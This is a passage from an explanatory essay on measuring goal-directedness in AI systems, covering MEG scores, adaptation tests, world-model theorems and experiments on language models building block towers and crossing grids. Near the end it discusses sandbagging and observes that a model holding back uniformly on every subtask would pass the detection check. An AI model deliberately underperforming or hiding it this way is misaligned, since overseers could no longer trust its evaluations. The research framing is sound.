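| Frozen mouse, both | 3,000 to 1 for device | 0 |
| Mouse that uses the lamp, both | 62 to 1 for agent | 0.69 |

On the combined record, both behavioural measures and the adaptation test indicate that the frozen mouse is not pursuing the cheese. Much of the dispute about frozen policies is therefore over which situations count as evidence. Orseau and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues score what the system does in the situations it meets. Kenton and colleagues also consider what it would do if its actions had other effects. Orseau and colleagues seem aware that the environment matters, because they suggest their approach could help people design environments in which artificial agents thrive as agents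 instead of performing device-like tasks.

This agreement depends on two choices by the observer. The first is whether the lamp may be part of the goal. The utility "get the cheese when the lamp is off and avoid it when the lamp is on" predicts the frozen mouse's behaviour perfectly, so if both the lamp and the cheese are target variables, its MEG is 0.69 again. In the Bayesian test, adding this goal and its opposite to the list raises the probability of "agent" from about 0.0003 to 0.97. Although the goal looks contrived, MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instruction among the target variables for systems that take their goal as an input, and a lamp is mathematically no different from an instruction. A prior that favours short descriptions would help by giving the lamp goal less weight than "step towards the cheese", which is shorter.

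The other choice concerns what the mouse could have known. If the experimenter removes the lamp and mixes the two kinds of trial at random, no policy gets the cheese more than half the time, so every mouse has a MEG of zero for cheese, however capable it is. In the Bayesian test, the observer might assume that an agent in the mouse's place would never have found out about the reversal. The goal of getting the cheese then predicts all twenty steps, and the probability of "agent" is 0.85 against devices that react only to the cheese's side. When the reversal was visible, the probability was about 0.00003 for the same steps and devices.

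AlphaGo's policy network is like the mouse without a lamp. If someone reverses the rules of Go, nothing on the board shows it. An observer who combined games under both sets of rules would count the network's failure to respond as evidence against a goal, although the network had no way to discover the change. Kenton and colleagues would reply that the failure should count, because an experimenter can tell a person about the new rules but would have to retrain a frozen network that has no input for them.

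### Distribution shift as a problem for behavioural scores

A system's distribution is the mixture of situations in which it operates, and a *distribution shift* is a change in that mixture. MacDermott and colleagues point out that because MEG depends on the distribution, two almost identical policies can have arbitrarily different scores. This can happen, for example, if the policies differ in their first actions and those actions lead to different situations.

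Suppose two mice each begin by choosing a door. The left door leads to ten rooms in a row, each with cheese on one side, and the right door leads to ten rooms without any. The mice differ only in their choice of door. In all twenty rooms they have the same policy, which is to go to the cheese whenever there is some. The mouse that goes left makes eleven choices that are uniquely best for getting cheese, so it scores 7.6. The mouse that goes right scores 0.69, all of it from the door. Adding more rooms would widen the gap without limit. Both scores are valid descriptions of what the mice did, but they are a poor guide to how the second mouse would behave if someone carried it through the left door.

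The frozen mouse's score also depends on the share of trials in which the evaluator reverses its steps. With the lamp visible and cheese as the only target, the mouse scores 0.64 if 1% of trials are reversed, 0.37 if 10% are, and 0.13 if 25% are. The score falls to zero at 50% and then rises again. If the evaluator reverses few or no trials, the mouse will therefore look strongly directed towards cheese.

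The same arithmetic explains how training can produce such a mouse. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward over a fixed distribution of training situations. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that a policy pursuing the wrong goal can come close to the best average if too few of those situations distinguish the wrong goal from the right one. If 1% of the training trials are reversed, a mouse that always steps towards the cheese succeeds 99% of the time, so a training process that accepts any policy within two percentage points of the best will accept it. In a world where all steps are reversed, its success rate falls to zero. The theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't estimate how often. The paper proposes minimising worst-case regret instead, which for the frozen mouse is equally high however rare the reversals are.

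*RoboAda* (2026) studies a less tidy version of this problem, in which frozen robot policies succeed less often when the physics changes in ways they can't see. It tests five policies on a benchmark of 40 tasks, and some tests perturb the actions the robot carries out. It proposes adding a component that keeps a probability for each of several explicit hypotheses about what has changed. A goal-directedness score measured under normal conditions wouldn't predict the drop in success, and the drop wouldn't show that the robot had stopped pursuing its task in any ordinary sense.

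### Measuring goals under interventions

If evaluators measured MEG under interventions, as MacDermott and colleagues propose, a system's "true" goals would be the ones that keep predicting its behaviour well across distribution shifts. A spurious goal would predict the behaviour well only under particular conditions, perhaps because the goal correlates with a true one. Nobody seems to have published this extension yet.

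Besides new data, the extension would need a rule for combining the scores from different worlds, because several rules are possible and they give different results for the frozen mouse.

| How to combine the two worlds | Frozen mouse | Mouse that uses the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Score each world separately and take the average | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Fit one goal and one rationality parameter to both worlds | 0 | 0.69 |
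| Fit both in the normal world and score predictions in the reversed one | −∞ | 0.69 |

The simple average fails completely because it lets the evaluator attribute opposite goals to the same mouse. The last method comes closest to testing whether a goal keeps predicting the mouse's behaviour, but it penalises a confident wrong prediction without limit. Its score is a finite −0.64 for a frozen mouse that steps towards the cheese only 80% of the time. Fitting one goal to both worlds avoids infinite penalties, but the result depends on how many trials come from each world. An evaluator could also report the lowest score that a single goal achieves in any of the worlds, so that many ordinary trials couldn't hide a failure.

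Whichever method evaluators choose, they have to know what changed. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents shifts as interventions in a causal model, and notes that different interventions can produce the same change in distribution. Data from before and after a shift therefore don't always identify the intervention. For example, if a mouse goes left and right equally often, reversing its steps doesn't change how often it ends up in each place. This is a good reason to run controlled experiments instead of waiting for shifts to happen on their own.

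The nearest experiment so far is by Arghal and colleagues, who gave a language-model agent a series of grids to cross. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, and found no statistically significant difference in the agent's performance. This makes it less likely that the agent was relying on quirks of a particular layout. But they didn't calculate MEG or change what the agent's actions do. The action for moving right still moved the agent right, so a frozen policy that reads the grid correctly would pass.

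Looking inside the system might avoid the need to test every situation. MacDermott and colleagues say that if researchers could reverse engineer the algorithm a neural network has learnt, they might be able to tell which variables it is directed towards in a way that holds under distribution shifts. In 2024, they considered this research to be in its infancy and thought behavioural measures were more practical for the time being. They also hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take the network's hidden states as input, which would use more than its behaviour.

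### When a fixed rule counts as adapting

The mouse that uses the lamp shows that better evidence would not settle everything. It could be following a fixed table with four entries, one for each combination of cheese and lamp, which would make its policy as frozen as the first mouse's. Yet it gets the highest possible MEG on the combined record, and the Bayesian test favours "agent" by 62 to 1.

The adaptation test could go either way. If the model includes the lamp as something the mouse observes, its policy is the whole table, and the table stays the same when the experimenter reverses the meaning of the lamp. The mouse then fails for the same reason as the first one. If the model leaves the lamp out, its policy is a rule from the cheese's side to a step. That rule does change when the steps reverse, so the mouse adapts. (Further experiments would have to check whether it does so for the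 sake of the cheese, or whether the lamp controls it as the wire controlled the toy mouse's steering.)

Some later work makes the change an input. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024), who both worked on "Discovering Agents", write the agent's policy as π(d | observations, σ), where σ is the shift in the environment or the agent's own estimate of it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent as a map from interventions to policies, and calls it robustly capable if the resulting policy is optimal under every shift. In its example, an agent uses a report to answer questions about the wind. If the wind measurements become unreliable, a robustly capable agent stops trusting the report and relies on the remaining measurements or the prior probability of wind. The paper adds that its results also apply to systems that aren't agentic,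 so this definition is not meant as a test of agency.

A map of this kind can itself be frozen, but its output must vary with the change in the right way. The output never does so for the first mouse, but it does in one case for the mouse with the lamp, and that case needs only two more table entries.

Handling many kinds of change is much more demanding. Richens and Everitt prove that if a policy stays close enough to optimal under all local shifts, meaning changes to individual variables in the environment, someone who knows only the policy can reconstruct the causal network behind the environment. In their example, a doctor who can adapt this way must know approximately how treatments affect diseases and how diseases and symptoms cause one another. A frozen system that met this standard would have to contain the same kind of knowledge, so it would be odd to class it with a mouse that steps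 towards the cheese and always misses.

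## Counting the training process or the context as part of the system

A thermostat fails the adaptation test by itself but passes when its creation process is counted as part of the system, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. A training run with reversed controls would have produced a different policy, so they consider the training process an agent even though the trained policy generally isn't one.

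They also think this wider system is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

Tom Everitt extended this to evolution in the forum discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work. Ryan Carey had asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, and he said the same of the ant. He contrasted such cases with "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed.

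### Whether the goal belongs to the maker or the product

The argument for counting the maker as part of the system is that only the designers respond when circumstances change. They can consider a room with a cooler in it and draw a new circuit without any contribution from the old thermostat. Similarly, when someone changes the reward in a training run, the training algorithm responds by adjusting the network's weights. Including the maker also helps to separate design from accident. A plumber who chose a rock to block a pipe would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe, but nobody chose the size of a rock that rolled into the pipe.

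This argument applies too broadly, though. A locksmith would have cut a different key for a different lock, so every key is part of an agent if we include its locksmith. That is true, but it doesn't help to distinguish a key from a chess program.

The argument for counting only the trained policy as the system is that the policy keeps working after training ends. Knowing that another training run would have produced a different policy is little help in predicting what this one will do.

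A trained system's goal may also differ from the one that training selected for. Suppose the cheese is always on a yellow square during training, and the mouse learns to walk to yellow squares. If the experimenter moves the cheese to blue squares and retrains the mouse, it learns to walk to blue ones. The mouse and its training together therefore adapt to where the cheese is, so a test that counts training as part of the system labels getting the cheese as the utility. But without retraining, the mouse walks to an empty yellow square even when the cheese is on a blue one. The test correctly identifies what training selected for but gives the wrong prediction for this mouse.

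In his critique of Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov objects that most readers think of agents as physical systems. Some philosophical frameworks treat a thing and the process that made it as one object extended through time, but he expects most people to find this counterintuitive. He adds that a "learnt policy" can mean an abstract description of behaviour or a copy of it on a storage device, and neither seems like an agent. He would reserve the word "agent" for the physical machine that acts on the policy.

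This is partly a dispute about words, but the wider test can sometimes be carried out. An experimenter can repeat a small training run with reversed controls. The test will remain a thought experiment for a human reflex, because nobody can repeat human evolution.

Whether to include the training process should depend on whether it is still running. If a company retrains its recommender every night on the previous day's clicks, the deployed system adapts with a delay of about a day, and a causal model that left out training would misdescribe the system. If training has ended for good, a causal model that includes it describes the policy's history. That history can suggest which goals to test for, but only tests of the policy can show whether it has them.

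### When news of the change reaches the input

A frozen policy can respond to a change without its maker's help if its input indicates the change. Suppose a network controls the mouse's steps and receives the message "controls normal" or "controls reversed" before each trial. It chooses the steps accordingly and always reaches the cheese, although its weights never change.

The result of the adaptation test depends on the graph, as it did with the lamp. Let C be the side with the cheese, D the mouse's step, X its position and U whether it gets the cheese. N is the setting of the controls, which the note records accurately. A tilde marks a variable's mechanism.

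| | News as an observation | News of a changed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows into the step | C → D, N → D | C → D |
| Arrows into the position | D → X, N → X | D → X |
| Arrows into the utility | C → U, X → U | C → U, X → U |
| The policy D̃ | rule from cheese and note to step | rule from cheese to step |
| What a reversal changes | the value of N | the mechanism X̃ |
| What changes in response | the step D | the policy D̃ |
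| Arrow from X̃ to D̃ | no | yes |

In the first graph, changing X̃ means changing what the two settings do. The network then fails for the same reason the mouse did when the lamp's meaning changed.

The right graph depends on how the experiment is run as well as on the network. In Kenton and colleagues' repeated-episode interpretation, a setting that changes from one trial to the next is an ordinary event, which gives the first graph. A setting that stays the same for weeks, with the note always in view, is a mechanism, which gives the second. The same frozen network can therefore pass or fail depending on how often the experimenter changes the setting.

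Even in the second graph, the network's goal may not be the one we expect. Suppose the network can read only those two notes. If the experimenter starts handing out cheese by coin toss, the network still heads for the square that used to earn cheese, and it still reverses its steps when the controls reverse. If a conveyor belt carries the mouse to one side whatever it does, the network doesn't respond to the belt's direction, because neither note includes it. The arrow from X̃ to D̃ therefore meets both conditions for a terminal arrow, and the algorithms label the mouse's position as the network's utility, although the designer may have meant the network to get cheese. For the cheese to be the utility, the network would also have to respond to information about how the mouse can get it.

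A system can also get the news from the results of its actions instead of a written note. Suppose the floor is icy, so that the mouse reaches the side it chose in 75% of trials if the controls are normal and 25% if they are reversed. It can see the cheese, and its policy starts with odds of 99 to 1 against a reversal. By Bayes' rule, every miss triples the odds in favour of a reversal and every success divides them by three. A reversal becomes more likely than not once misses outnumber successes by five, since 99 lies between 3⁴ (81) and 3⁵ (243). The best policy is therefore a fixed rule: step away from the cheese whenever misses lead by at least five, and towards it otherwise. If the controls are reversed, the mouse will take about ten trials on average to reach that lead.

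A language model with fixed weights could in principle do something similar, because its context can contain the results of its earlier actions. MacDermott and colleagues think language models are highly adaptive. They use Dennett's classification, in which Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning and Gregorian agents by learning from others. They say language models are probably Gregorian, the highest level, because people can teach them some things in the prompt and they learn many things from humans during pre-training.

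This is a judgement in a blog post, not an experimental result. It also combines adaptation during pre-training with learning from the prompt. Pre-training is part of the process that creates the model, so only learning from the prompt shows that the finished model can adapt. Even a model that can learn some things from a prompt may be poor at noticing that the effects of its own actions have changed. A direct experiment would keep the weights fixed, reverse what some of the model's commands do, and measure how many steps the model takes to compensate, both when it is told about the change and when it isn't.

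### A fixed rule that copes with many changes

A policy needs only a small table to handle two notes, but *Robust agents learn causal world models* by Richens and Everitt proves that coping with every local change requires the equivalent of a causal model. The policy in the proof receives a description of the change as an input. The result also covers policies that cope without the description, because they could receive it and ignore it.

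They consider *local interventions*, which change one variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on any other variable. Examples are setting it to a constant, adding a fixed amount to it, or swapping true and false. The experimenter can also mix interventions, carrying out each with a certain probability.

Their proof relies on finding the point at which the policy changes its decision. Suppose a mouse has to guess which side the cheese is on without seeing it, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter announces that in a fraction p of trials the cheese will go to the left regardless. The probability that it is on the right is now 0.9 × (1 − p), which falls to one half when p is 4/9. An optimal mouse therefore switches its guess from right to left as p rises past 4/9.

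An outsider who knows only how the mouse responds to each announcement can calculate the original probability. If the mouse switches at 4/9, that probability must have been 0.5 / (1 − 4/9), or 0.9.

The same method can reveal causes. Suppose there is also a hidden door, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 when the door is open and 0.3 when it is shut. If the experimenter announces that the door will be held open, the mouse switches to left at 4/9, as before. If the door will be held shut, the mouse guesses left from the start and switches to right only when the experimenter promises to move the cheese to the right in more than 2/7 of trials. This difference shows that the door influences the cheese. If the cheese influenced the door, holding the door in one position wouldn't affect the guesses.

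Richens and Everitt prove that if the policy is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, these switching points are almost always enough to recover the whole causal network of variables that influence the utility, with all its probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes how widely the outcome varies without changing its average. A policy that maximises expected utility need not respond to such a variable.

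If the policy is only close to optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to its regret, as long as the regret is small. Some weak causal influences may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good policies for such changes. They conclude that the policy and the model contain equivalent information.

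The theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the best policy must depend on the probabilities in the environment, since otherwise one fixed response could be optimal everywhere. Second, the decision must not affect the utility through the state of the environment. The second assumption is reasonable for a diagnosis or a forecast, but it excludes the mouse, whose step affects its position and so whether it gets the cheese.

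The second assumption is a problem for the adaptation test, which is about changes in what a system's actions do. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove it, because it mainly simplifies the proof. In some cases, a modeller can also avoid the problem by drawing a different graph. If the graph leaves out the mouse's position, and utility depends directly on the mouse's step, the cheese and the setting of the controls, then reversing the controls is just a local intervention on their setting. The theorem then applies, provided the mouse also copes with all the other changes.

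Showing that a policy copes with one reversal doesn't show that it has a causal model of its environment. The theorem guarantees such a model only if the policy copes with far more changes than anyone could test individually.

### New goals in an unchanged world

A system may also have to cope with a new goal while its environment stays the same. MacDermott and colleagues call this *retargetability*, as distinct from *robustness*, which concerns changes in the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for retargetable systems that resembles the earlier one for robust systems.

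Their policy is a fixed function of the history so far and a goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a certain state and then another, or several such sequences joined by "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The policy has a maximum failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

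The theorem says that an observer can recover a world model from such a policy without any access to its weights. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" can refer to many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Here it means an estimate of the probability P of moving from one state to another after a given action. The estimate's error is at most

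√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the mouse on ice, let P be the probability of moving as intended, which is 0.75. A perfect policy for goals of depth 101 determines P to within about 0.06. A policy that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one determines P just as precisely if the goals have a depth of 1,001. A system that can achieve very long goals even occasionally must therefore contain quite accurate information about its world.

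The proof uses goals that force the policy to choose between two incompatible options. For example, an observer could ask the mouse to predict, by its first step, how often it will slip in a hundred attempts to move right. Stepping left means predicting at most k slips, stepping right means predicting more than k, and the mouse succeeds only if its prediction is correct. If each attempt has a 0.25 probability of a slip, a perfect policy steps left when k is 25 or more and right when k is smaller. By varying k, the observer can find where the first step switches and infer that about a quarter of attempts end in a slip.

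Richens and colleagues prove that a *myopic* policy, which pursues only what happens immediately after the next action, need not reveal anything about the environment's transition probabilities, even if it is optimal. A simple reaction that always produces the best immediate result therefore isn't evidence of a world model.

They tested a version of their recovery method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This suggests that the method can work even when the assumption doesn't fully hold, at least in small worlds.

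The theorem assumes that the policy can see the complete state of the world, that each state is reachable from every other, and that the transition probabilities never change. The last assumption limits what we can infer from the theorem about adaptation. For example, a policy that can reach any destination we name could still go the wrong way if someone secretly reversed its controls.

Richens and colleagues also argue that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose pressing a button makes a lamp and a buzzer come on together. To plan for either outcome, a system only needs to know that the button produces both. But if someone disconnects the buzzer, the system has to know whether the buzzer made the lamp light or the other way round.

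The theorem also doesn't show that a system uses its model to plan, only that the policy's choices determine the model. Richens and colleagues explicitly avoid deeper claims about what the system knows. Their result is still stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that any good controller of a system must be a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, that theorem only shows that a certain kind of optimal controller has a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, so by this standard Dennett's lectern would count as a model of its surroundings.

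### Reading a machine's changing state as beliefs

The mouse that counts its misses has a fixed policy, but what it "believes" about the controls changes. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo base a definition of agency on such changes. They say their definition differs from that of Kenton and colleagues in not taking into account how the system was created.

They start with a machine that has an internal state. Each input moves the machine to a new state according to a fixed rule, which may involve chance, and the state determines the output. This description is general enough for the digital computers that control most artificial agents. An observer then imagines a world with hidden states, gives the machine a reward function, and interprets every internal state as a set of beliefs about the hidden state. The interpretation is consistent if it meets two conditions:

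1. After each input that the imagined world allows, the machine's new state represents the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce from the old ones.
2. The machine's output is always the optimal action for its current beliefs and the imagined reward.

Biehl and Virgo call the machine together with such a decision problem an agent.

Their example uses a decision problem that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. When the number is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2, the machine takes the first of two actions. In the imagined world, the hidden state then becomes 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each, and one of two signals appears. The first signal has probability 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. If the machine receives it, Bayes' rule gives a probability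 of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25 for state 1, and so does the machine's own formula. For the second signal, both give 2/3.

The counting mouse fits this definition too. A lead of k misses represents odds of 3ᵏ to 99 that the controls are reversed, and the mouse always takes the best step for those odds. We don't have to decide how long a round is or whether the mouse's policy has changed, because the definition depends on the rule for changing states, not on which state the mouse is in.

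However, the frozen mouse that always steps towards the cheese also fits. It needs only two states, "the cheese is on the left" and "the cheese is on the right", and its steps are optimal if it wants the cheese and believes that the controls are normal. Reversing the controls doesn't change this, because Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent but not correct. By their definition, the mouse together with that decision problem is still an agent, though its belief about the controls is now false.

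Even a mouse that always goes left has a consistent interpretation if we imagine that it is rewarded for going left. McGregor and colleagues later proved this permissiveness as a theorem. The definition would be stricter if it required the machine to have beliefs about what its actions do, and required that those beliefs can change. The counting mouse would then pass and the frozen mouse would fail. The adaptation test gives the same results when each trial is a round, but it requires retraining the mice.

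Besides knowledge of the machine's internal dynamics, the definition requires exact Bayesian updating and exactly optimal actions, which few trained networks are likely to achieve. Richens and colleagues suggest a variant of their own theorem that avoids both requirements. It assumes that a policy is close to optimal according to its own model of the world, rather than that it does well in the real world. The same algorithm then approximately recovers that model from the policy's choices, even if the model is wrong. However, the variant assumes from the start that the system has a world model, which is part of what a test of agency might be expected to determine.

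## Measuring goal-directedness in language models with fixed weights

A language model under test is usually a fixed policy whose actions depend on a long history. MEG applies to such policies, but scoring a model on its own text is trivial, and any other target requires a causal model of the text's effects. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Arghal and colleagues, and Xu and Rivera all measured something easier. None of them calculated a language model's MEG, compared an agent description of the model with a device description, or changed what its commands do to see whether it would adapt.

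### Comparing a model with its own abilities

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how fully a model uses its capabilities to achieve a goal stated in its prompt. By this definition, a model that builds a poor tower because it can't measure blocks accurately may still be fully goal-directed. A model that could measure them accurately but takes only one quick reading is not. The score is

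GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (E[R_π*] − E[R_π₀])

where R is the total reward, π is the model's policy, π₀ chooses actions at random, and π* is the best policy available to a system with the same capabilities. A model that fully uses its capabilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means that the researchers misjudged its capabilities.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of three blocks, which are 10, 9 and 6 cm tall. Choosing at random averages 16.67 cm. If the model made full use of its ability to measure, it would pick the best pair (19 cm) in 90% of attempts and the next best (16 cm) in the rest, averaging 18.7 cm. It actually picks the best pair in 60% of attempts and the next best in the rest, averaging 17.8 cm. Its goal-directedness score is (17.8 − 16.67) / (18.7 − 16.67), or about 0.56.

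Nobody can directly observe what a model would achieve by fully using its capabilities. The researchers therefore break each task into smaller ones, test the model on those separately, and simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in the separate tests.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
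| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best |
| Plan and execute | Choose an arrangement as above and build it | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, choose an arrangement and build it | All five |

Each block is between 5 and 10 cm tall. A command to measure a block returns a reading with a standard deviation of 10% of its height, and the model can take any number of readings. Repeated readings make it much easier to tell which of two similar blocks is taller. With one reading each, a 9 cm block measures shorter than an 8 cm block about 20% of the time, but averaging nine readings of each reduces this to less than 1%.

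For information gathering, the researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then run a simulation 10,000 times, each time adding such errors to the true heights, stacking the two blocks that appear tallest, and recording the tower's real height. A commenter in an online discussion titled *GDM paper* (GDM is Google DeepMind) found it unclear how the method could work for a task with only one subtask. The simulation fills in the missing step by assuming that the model would always stack the two blocks with the highest estimates.

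### What eight models did with the blocks

In March and April 2025, the researchers tested three models from Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash), three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Each model attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. They also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

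Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their capabilities. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the margin was too small to be certain. According to the *GDM paper* discussion, both scored over 95% and GPT-4 scored over 70%. The commenters concluded that the benchmark was already mostly saturated, leaving little room to measure whether later models were more goal-directed.

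Models often lost points by measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking them. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block could be that tall.

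A model's goal-directedness score can differ considerably from its performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got very high goal-directedness scores on it because they did about as well as their separate abilities predicted. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement as a separate task, but they got lower goal-directedness scores because they did no better than the other models on the full task.

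Worse performance in longer contexts does not fully explain the shortfalls. To test this, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation, which made the context at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The researchers also compared this order with how high a tower each model built when the tower kept falling down, and with how many readings each model took when estimating a single height. Both results broadly matched it, except for some of the Gemini models. This is decent evidence that the score measures something general, at least within tasks involving blocks. The researchers would like to see it tested on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

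In another experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions included an added line telling it either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance on information gathering and discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below what its capabilities would have allowed.

### Why MEG can give a different answer

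MEG doesn't separate a system's capabilities from how it uses them. For example, three mice can each go towards or away from a piece of cheese, where getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1.

| Mouse | Gets the cheese | Could get it | GD | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sense of smell, full effort | 80% | 80% | 1 | 0.19 |
| Good sense of smell, partial effort | 80% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.19 |
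| Good sense of smell, full effort | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.69 |

MEG gives the first two mice the same score because they behave the same way, while GD gives the first and third the same score because both make full use of their capabilities. A mouse that can barely do better than chance could also have a GD of 1, although its behaviour would provide almost no evidence that it was looking for cheese.

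GD is more useful than MEG for finding out whether a test has brought out a model's full ability. It also avoids the problem of the robot whose MEG is low because a faulty motor makes it move badly. But GD requires a task that divides neatly into parts and a model that clearly understands how those parts fit together. In the reported experiments, the models nearly always understood this, but some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

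Comparing a model only with itself has a more serious weakness. Suppose a model always measures a block exactly once, whether or not measuring is the whole task. Its estimates are equally poor in both cases, so the simulation predicts a poor tower, the model builds one, and its GD is 1. The researchers assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, and they argue that their results support this. The results show that models often do better on the small tasks, but they don't show that models fully use their capabilities there.

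This also limits the *GDM paper*'s suggestion that an unexpectedly low score could be treated as a warning that a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming in a test. That would work for a model that holds back only on the larger task, but a model that held back equally on every part would look fully goal-directed.

A low GD score also has more than one explanation. GD concerns only the goal in the prompt, but training may have given the model other aims, such as keeping its answers short. Taking one reading per block might serve that aim well. An observer who made answer length a target variable might therefore find a high MEG for brevity in the same behaviour that produced a low GD for tall towers.

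A high GD does not establish that a system is an agent under the other two definitions. A fixed routine that measures every block ten times, averages the readings and stacks the two tallest would do very well at information gathering. But a Bayesian observer could reasonably count the routine as a device because its description is short. GD does not include this comparison between device and agent descriptions.

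The tests also don't measure whether a model adapts when the consequences of its actions change. The weights stayed fixed during the tests, although the models could use earlier readings in the conversation. In the plan-and-execute task, the environment replaced each action with a random one 20% of the time and sometimes added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its replies. A model could correct the random errors by moving misplaced blocks, but the commands had the same effects throughout, so a high score doesn't show what the model would do if those effects changed.

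### A language model crossing a grid

Arghal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model is given a text version of a grid showing walls, a goal and its own position, and chooses to move up, down, left or right. The grids range from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like. For each of the 30 combinations of size and wall density, they generated ten grids and ran the model ten times on each.

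The model made a shortest-path move every time on open grids and 66.6% of the time in mazes. Its average across wall densities fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. It did as well on reflected and rotated grids as on the originals, which is expected of a system that heads for the goal wherever it is, but it did much worse on some routes than on others.

In grids where a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. In grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, even though the key was useless and the instructions still asked for the shortest route. Of its moves that were not on a shortest route, 75% went towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learnt to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its prompt.

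They also built grids with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Treating this as a single choice between two routes gives an MEG of about 0.06 for getting the key, out of a possible 0.69. That is a weak preference, and part of it may be unrelated to the key. The researchers ran the same grids without keys, but they don't report how often the model took the same route anyway, only how much the routes overlapped.

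Their environment would be a good place to calculate MEG properly, because it is a Markov decision process with four actions and a known goal, and the researchers already estimate the model's policy from how often it chooses each move. A high score for reaching the goal would mean the goal predicts these moves much better than chance. To compare agents with devices, they would also need rival rules, such as "reduce the distance to the goal unless there is a wall in the way", which might predict the model's mistakes better than a goal does.

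The tests changed the environment's layout, but each new layout appeared in the prompt and the four commands always did the same thing. The model's weights didn't change either. Its prompt contained the instructions, the current grid and, in the tests with keys, whether the model was carrying one, but no record of its previous moves. If someone had secretly swapped "up" and "down", the model could not have discovered this from its prompt.

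In a preliminary test, Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the model came near them, and gave it the full history of the run. GPT-OSS-20B still retraced its steps unnecessarily and moved towards known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more capable model, made the same mistakes. In its written reasoning, it focused on its current position and neglected its past actions. Even with a full history, a model that reasoned this way would probably also be slow to notice that the effects of its commands had changed, though newer models may have overcome the problem.

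### Reading a map from the model's activations

A model can make a wrong move because it has a wrong belief about the grid or because it lacks a goal. To distinguish between these, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict particular information from a model's internal activations. For each square, the probes predict whether it is open or contains a wall, the goal or the agent.

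A two-layer neural network used as a probe classified about 70% of squares correctly, with a maximum of 75.7% on 11 × 11 grids. A linear probe classified 39.1% correctly on grids of that size. The two-layer probe usually labelled the goal's square correctly, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its best single prediction for the position of the goal or the agent was, on average, less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

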